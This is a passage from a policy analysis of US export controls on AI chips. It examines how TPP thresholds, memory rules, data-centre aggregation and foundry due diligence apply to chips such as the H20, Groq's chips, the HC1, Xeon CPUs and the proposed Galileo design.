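The Groq figures come from *Large Language Model Inference Acceleration* (2024), a survey that gives the chip's size and a rate of more than a trillion operations per second per square millimetre. These figures put the chip in the same category as an H100, even though it has only 0.23 GB of memory and is made on an old 14-nanometre process.

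The HC1 rows are only an illustration. They use Taalas's reported speed and two operations per weight for each token:

2 × 8 billion × 17,000 = 272 trillion operations a second

This rate is for one user's stream of text and is not an official rating. The chip's theoretical peak could be much higher if its layers can work on different users' tokens at the same time. If the operations count as 8-bit, a peak only about 10% above the single-user rate would put the HC1 in the lower category.

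On this rough estimate, the HC1 has a lower TPP than the H20. But the HC1 produces 17,000 tokens a second for one user, while the H20's memory limits it to about 250 when it runs the same model with 16-bit weights. TPP is a poor measure of how fast a chip can serve a model when the weights are part of the circuit.

A regulator would have more reason to ask which model a chip contains if the model were hardwired into it. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 but never enforced, would have required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removed the category covering these weights. A future hardwired chip with secret, highly capable weights might therefore need no licence if its TPP were low enough.

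### The H20

The first rules, from October 2022, covered chips that combined a high rate of arithmetic with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later, BIS removed link speed from the criteria and added performance density, as National Law Review (2023) explains, and exporting either chip then required a licence. By then the H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months, according to IFP.

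NVIDIA's next chip for China was the H20, which uses the H100's design with most of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It stays just within two limits, with a TPP of 2,368 against 2,400 and a performance density of 2.9 against 3.2. The rules set no limit on memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could give the H20 more than the H100:

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 990 trillion | 148 trillion |
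| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Most tokens per second, Llama 3 8B, one user | 209 | 250 |

IFP says the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. That is almost exactly the difference in their memory bandwidth, so the figure probably describes decode. Prefill depends on arithmetic speed, and the H20 could take nearly seven times as long as the H100 to do it. Even so, a chip that decodes quickly is useful for reinforcement learning as well as for serving customers.

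In April 2025, IFP reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. It argued that the orders would break a separate rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China unless the buyers spread the chips over around 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had restricted H20 exports because of the supercomputer rule. The government could therefore stop the sales without changing the thresholds, but IFP estimated that China already had about a million H20s.

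The restriction lasted only a few months. In August 2025, the Trump administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. China then blocked purchases of the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies report it will ship Groq-based LPUs to China by year-end*.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased export licensing for more powerful chips. BIS's default had been to refuse licences for China and Macau, but it would now consider case by case chips with a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6,500 GB/s of bandwidth to DRAM, the type of memory in HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia disputes allegation it is preparing a custom version of Groq* (2026) reports that by March, NVIDIA had licences to sell its H200 to Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government.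 Deliveries followed in August.

The H200 has the same peak rate of arithmetic as the H100, so its TPP is 6.7 times the H20's. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new policy reduced the performance gap between restricted and available chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. Nothing about the H20's design caused that change. Even a measure that identifies powerful chips perfectly will not keep them out of a country if the exporting government licenses their sale.

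### Counting a whole data centre

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them in another country. The November 2026 rule addresses this by adding up TPP across a data centre, or across several linked ones. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. That threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

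At 40% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 13 months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations, so the rule is a substantial obstacle to very large runs. It restricts inference much less, since the same chips could produce about 3.6 million tokens a second with an 8-billion-weight model.

A limit based on TPP also permits very different amounts of memory depending on the chip's design. The same allowance covers about 2,070 first-generation Groq chips, with 476 GB of memory in total, or 750 H100s, with 60,000 GB. The rule applies only to chips in the upper and lower categories, so a centre that contained only H20s would have no chips to count towards the allowance.

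One practical advantage of adding up TPP is that an inspector can combine GPUs, TPUs and Groq chips in a single total without knowing which models they run. More exact measures for each design would have to be converted to a common unit, and companies would argue about the conversion rates.

### CPUs that cross the limits

BIS probably didn't intend to restrict CPUs. CSET notes in an analysis that the agency's list of AI chips includes GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators but leaves out general-purpose processors. The thresholds still apply to any chip that exceeds them, and chipmakers have been adding matrix units to CPUs.

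CSET examined more than 900 AI chip products and found that Tesla's D1 chip and three versions of the Prodigy, a CPU from the start-up Tachyum, may need a full licence for export to China. Thirteen of Intel's Xeon server CPUs appeared to fall in the lower category.

CPU makers rarely publish the figure that TPP requires, so CSET calculates it as

operations per core per cycle × number of cores × cycles per second

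Suppose a Xeon has 64 cores, each of which can do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle. Its area is about 1,500 mm².

| Clock speed used | TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion cycles a second (boost) | 3,040 | 2.0 | Lower |
| 1.9 billion cycles a second (base) | 1,990 | 1.3 | None |

Whether this processor needs a licence depends on which clock speed is chosen. CSET used the boost speed where it could find one, but BIS had not said which speed to use.

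In practice, these CPUs do much less arithmetic than their ratings suggest. *LIA* (2025), a paper on using CPUs to help GPUs run language models, measured 20 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication on Intel's fourth-generation Xeons and 40 trillion on the sixth generation. If these were 16-bit operations, the faster result corresponds to a TPP of 640. An H100 also falls short of its peak, but that peak is 990 trillion operations a second.

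CSET argues that exempting CPUs would give China more chips for inference and could free some of its GPUs for developing models. Keeping the limits would cost American companies sales, and China provided 27% of Intel's revenue in 2023. The limits might also encourage Chinese buyers to switch to Chinese processors.

CSET expects that Intel and AMD could easily make versions of their CPUs for China with the matrix units turned off. Intel similarly disabled a vector unit in its 2021 desktop CPUs, first by updating their internal code and later by permanently changing the chips. A CPU without its matrix unit can still run a bank's database or a hospital's records system, so turning the unit off seems better than a general exemption. It also limits AI work on a general-purpose processor without anyone having to identify AI programs.

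### Specialised chips on an older process

US rules also restrict HBM and equipment for making advanced chips. The rules' effect depends partly on how much a designer can achieve without the newest factories. *Defying Moore*, a study in *Communications of the ACM*, examines whether a specialised chip made on a 12-nanometre process could match NVIDIA's 7-nanometre A100 and 5-nanometre H100.

The proposed design, Galileo, is a grid of tiles, each containing a simple processor core, a wide arithmetic unit and part of the chip's memory. Small programmable cores send data to the tiles without waiting for requests, whereas processor blocks on a GPU usually request the data they need. One transmission can supply many tiles. Galileo also leaves out GPU features that AI rarely needs, such as fast 64-bit arithmetic and very large sets of registers.

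The study modelled two versions and compared them with published results for NVIDIA's chips on MLPerf tests:

| | Smaller Galileo and A100 | Larger Galileo and H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Galileo's area | 498 mm² | 830 mm² |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | 324 and 312 trillion | 590 and 756 trillion |
| Galileo's speed at inference, GPU = 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Galileo's speed at training, GPU = 1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
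| Galileo's work per watt at inference, GPU = 1 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Galileo's work per watt at training, GPU = 1 | 6 | 3.0 |

(The H100's peak is lower here than elsewhere because it describes a lower-power version of the card.)

The study also estimates how much newer transistors help when the design stays the same. It assumes that arithmetic limits 64% of a language model workload's time, memory bandwidth limits 26% and other delays account for 10%. Moving from 12 to 3 nanometres makes the arithmetic about 14.5 times as fast. It doesn't help the memory part, because a 12-nanometre chip can use the same HBM. The overall gain is at most 2.9-fold, compared with the eightfold gain engineers would traditionally expect.

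These results make it plausible that good design can compensate for an older process, but nobody has built Galileo. The tests used single chips and mostly older kinds of model, such as image and speech recognition. The larger version did worse than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model. The study attributes this result to the H100's 8-bit arithmetic, which Galileo could also adopt. The larger version has only 32 GB of HBM, so storing a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights would take five chips, compared with two H100s.

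Both versions of Galileo would fall in the upper category of the chip export limits. The larger version has a TPP of 9,440 and a performance density of 11.4. The design would matter more to a country that can make 12-nanometre chips itself, though that country would still need HBM, which BIS began to restrict in December 2024. News of the planned restrictions leaked nearly six months earlier, and IFP reports that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply of HBM.

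### Chips without HBM

A designer can avoid HBM by keeping the weights in SRAM, but this takes far more silicon. Running an 8-billion-weight model on 70 of the first Groq chips uses about 51,000 mm² of silicon, over 60 times the area of the single H100 that could run it instead. Making those 70 chips takes roughly a full wafer, even if none has a defect. But they can be made on a 14-nanometre process, which China has. This would be expensive for a very large model, but a country that could not buy enough HBM might accept the cost.

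SRAM chips also expose a weakness in rules about memory. To restrict inference chips, IFP proposed that BIS either control any data-centre chip packaged with restricted HBM or add memory bandwidth as a criterion alongside TPP and performance density. The HBM rule would cover the H20 but miss the Groq chip and the HC1. A bandwidth rule could cover the Groq chip, whose SRAM delivers 80 terabytes a second, but only if the rule counted on-chip memory. The bandwidth limit in the January 2026 policy refers only to DRAM.

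Buyers in China may already want such chips. In March 2026, The Indian Express carried a Reuters report, *Nvidia preparing Groq chips that can be sold in Chinese market*, that NVIDIA was preparing Groq chips for China. One source said the chips would not be downgraded but could work with systems other than NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which can't be sold in China. Jensen Huang, then NVIDIA's chief executive, called the story "totally false", and NVIDIA later said it had no Groq product planned specifically for China.

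Foundries, the companies that make chips for others, can also miss these chips if they look for HBM. CSET describes earlier guidance that told foundries to investigate designs with both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The HC1 has about 53 billion transistors but, like most CPUs, no HBM, so it would not have triggered an investigation under that guidance.

BIS replaced this approach in January 2025. Foundries must now presume that an advanced chip belongs in the upper category unless shown otherwise. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, an approved designer can certify that the chip's TPP and performance density are low enough, or the foundry can show that the finished chip has few enough transistors. The limit was initially 30 billion, so the rule covers the HC1, which has more. The first Groq chip has about 27 billion and would pass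 the count. It would still need a licence because its TPP is above 4,800, but the foundry would have less reason to check.

### Measures based on a chip's design

TPP would be a better measure if chips with the same rating ran AI models at similar speeds. In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) tested this by simulating many chip designs with different combinations of features. They looked for designs that complied with the US rules and still ran language models well.

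In simulations, the best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip at prefill and 27% faster at decode. Decode gained more because the rules limit arithmetic but leave designers more freedom to improve memory. NVIDIA had already accepted less arithmetic performance in exchange for better memory with the H20. The results suggest that other chips could do the same, though a company would also have to consider manufacturing costs and software.

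Ning and Wentzlaff then looked for measures that predict performance better. With a good measure, chips with the same score should run a model at nearly the same speed. Adding limits on a chip's architecture to the usual performance figures could make the range of speeds up to 42.4 times narrower than using theoretical arithmetic performance alone. The improvement may be much smaller for other workloads.

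The same approach might replace the rules' distinction between chips for data centres and chips for other uses. CSET explains that lawyers currently look at whether a chip has data-centre features and whether the company advertises it for data centres, so the distinction depends partly on marketing. Other chips, such as those in gaming cards, are restricted only if their TPP reaches 4,800, and then more lightly. *Whack-a-Chip* calculates a TPP of 5,285 from the specifications of NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of that generation. Many slower cards stay below the limit, and *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, notes that some of them are suitable for AI work.

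Ning and Wentzlaff propose that regulators could instead define gaming chips by design limits that make them poor at AI. A rule might, for example, limit the size of the matrix units but not the circuits that draw images. This would be harder to evade than a rule about marketing, because a company couldn't get around it by changing how it advertises a chip. However, games increasingly use neural networks to improve their images, so gaming and AI workloads are becoming less distinct.

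Architectural limits would also need regular updates. A limit on the size of matrix units would be no use for regulating the HC1, which has the model in its wiring. Designers can move faster than regulators. They can make a compliant version of an existing chip in a few months by switching off part of it, while BIS took a year to replace its 2022 thresholds.

### More designers, few manufacturers

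Export controls could become harder to enforce as cloud companies and start-ups design their own chips, because BIS would have to assess more designs, each with its own number formats and memory. But most of these companies still rely on the same few factories. As far as public information shows, TSMC made all of the eight platforms that Golden and colleagues compared except Groq's. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023, and argues that this makes it easier to keep a register of advanced chips.

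Having few chip manufacturers helps enforce export rules only if those manufacturers know who their customers are. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced AI chip dies from TSMC. TSMC operates at such a large scale that one failure was enough to supply that many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the January 2025 checks on foundry customers as a response to such diversion.

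Shell companies could be harder to notice if there are more chip designers. If a foundry has five large AI customers, an unknown sixth that orders two million dies stands out. It would be less conspicuous among a hundred start-ups with unfamiliar designs. This seems a bigger problem than the extra work of calculating TPP, since a shell company can also supply false specifications.

The November 2026 rule makes the designer's identity more important. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that foundries need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has "approved" or "authorized" status. Only companies based in listed countries can become authorised, and Israel isn't on the list. This makes it harder for a shell company to place an order, but also gives established designers an advantage over honest newcomers.

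Control over TSMC and other foreign foundries will matter less if China can make enough chips at home. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei depended on its stock of TSMC dies through 2024 and 2025, but forecasts that capacity at SMIC, China's largest foundry, will stop being the bottleneck. Making millions of Huawei dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers, and SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000. Not all of those dies would work, and Huawei's current designs also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If HBM remains scarce while dies become plentiful, Chinese designers will have a strong reason to build chips that store model weights in SRAM or in the circuit itself.
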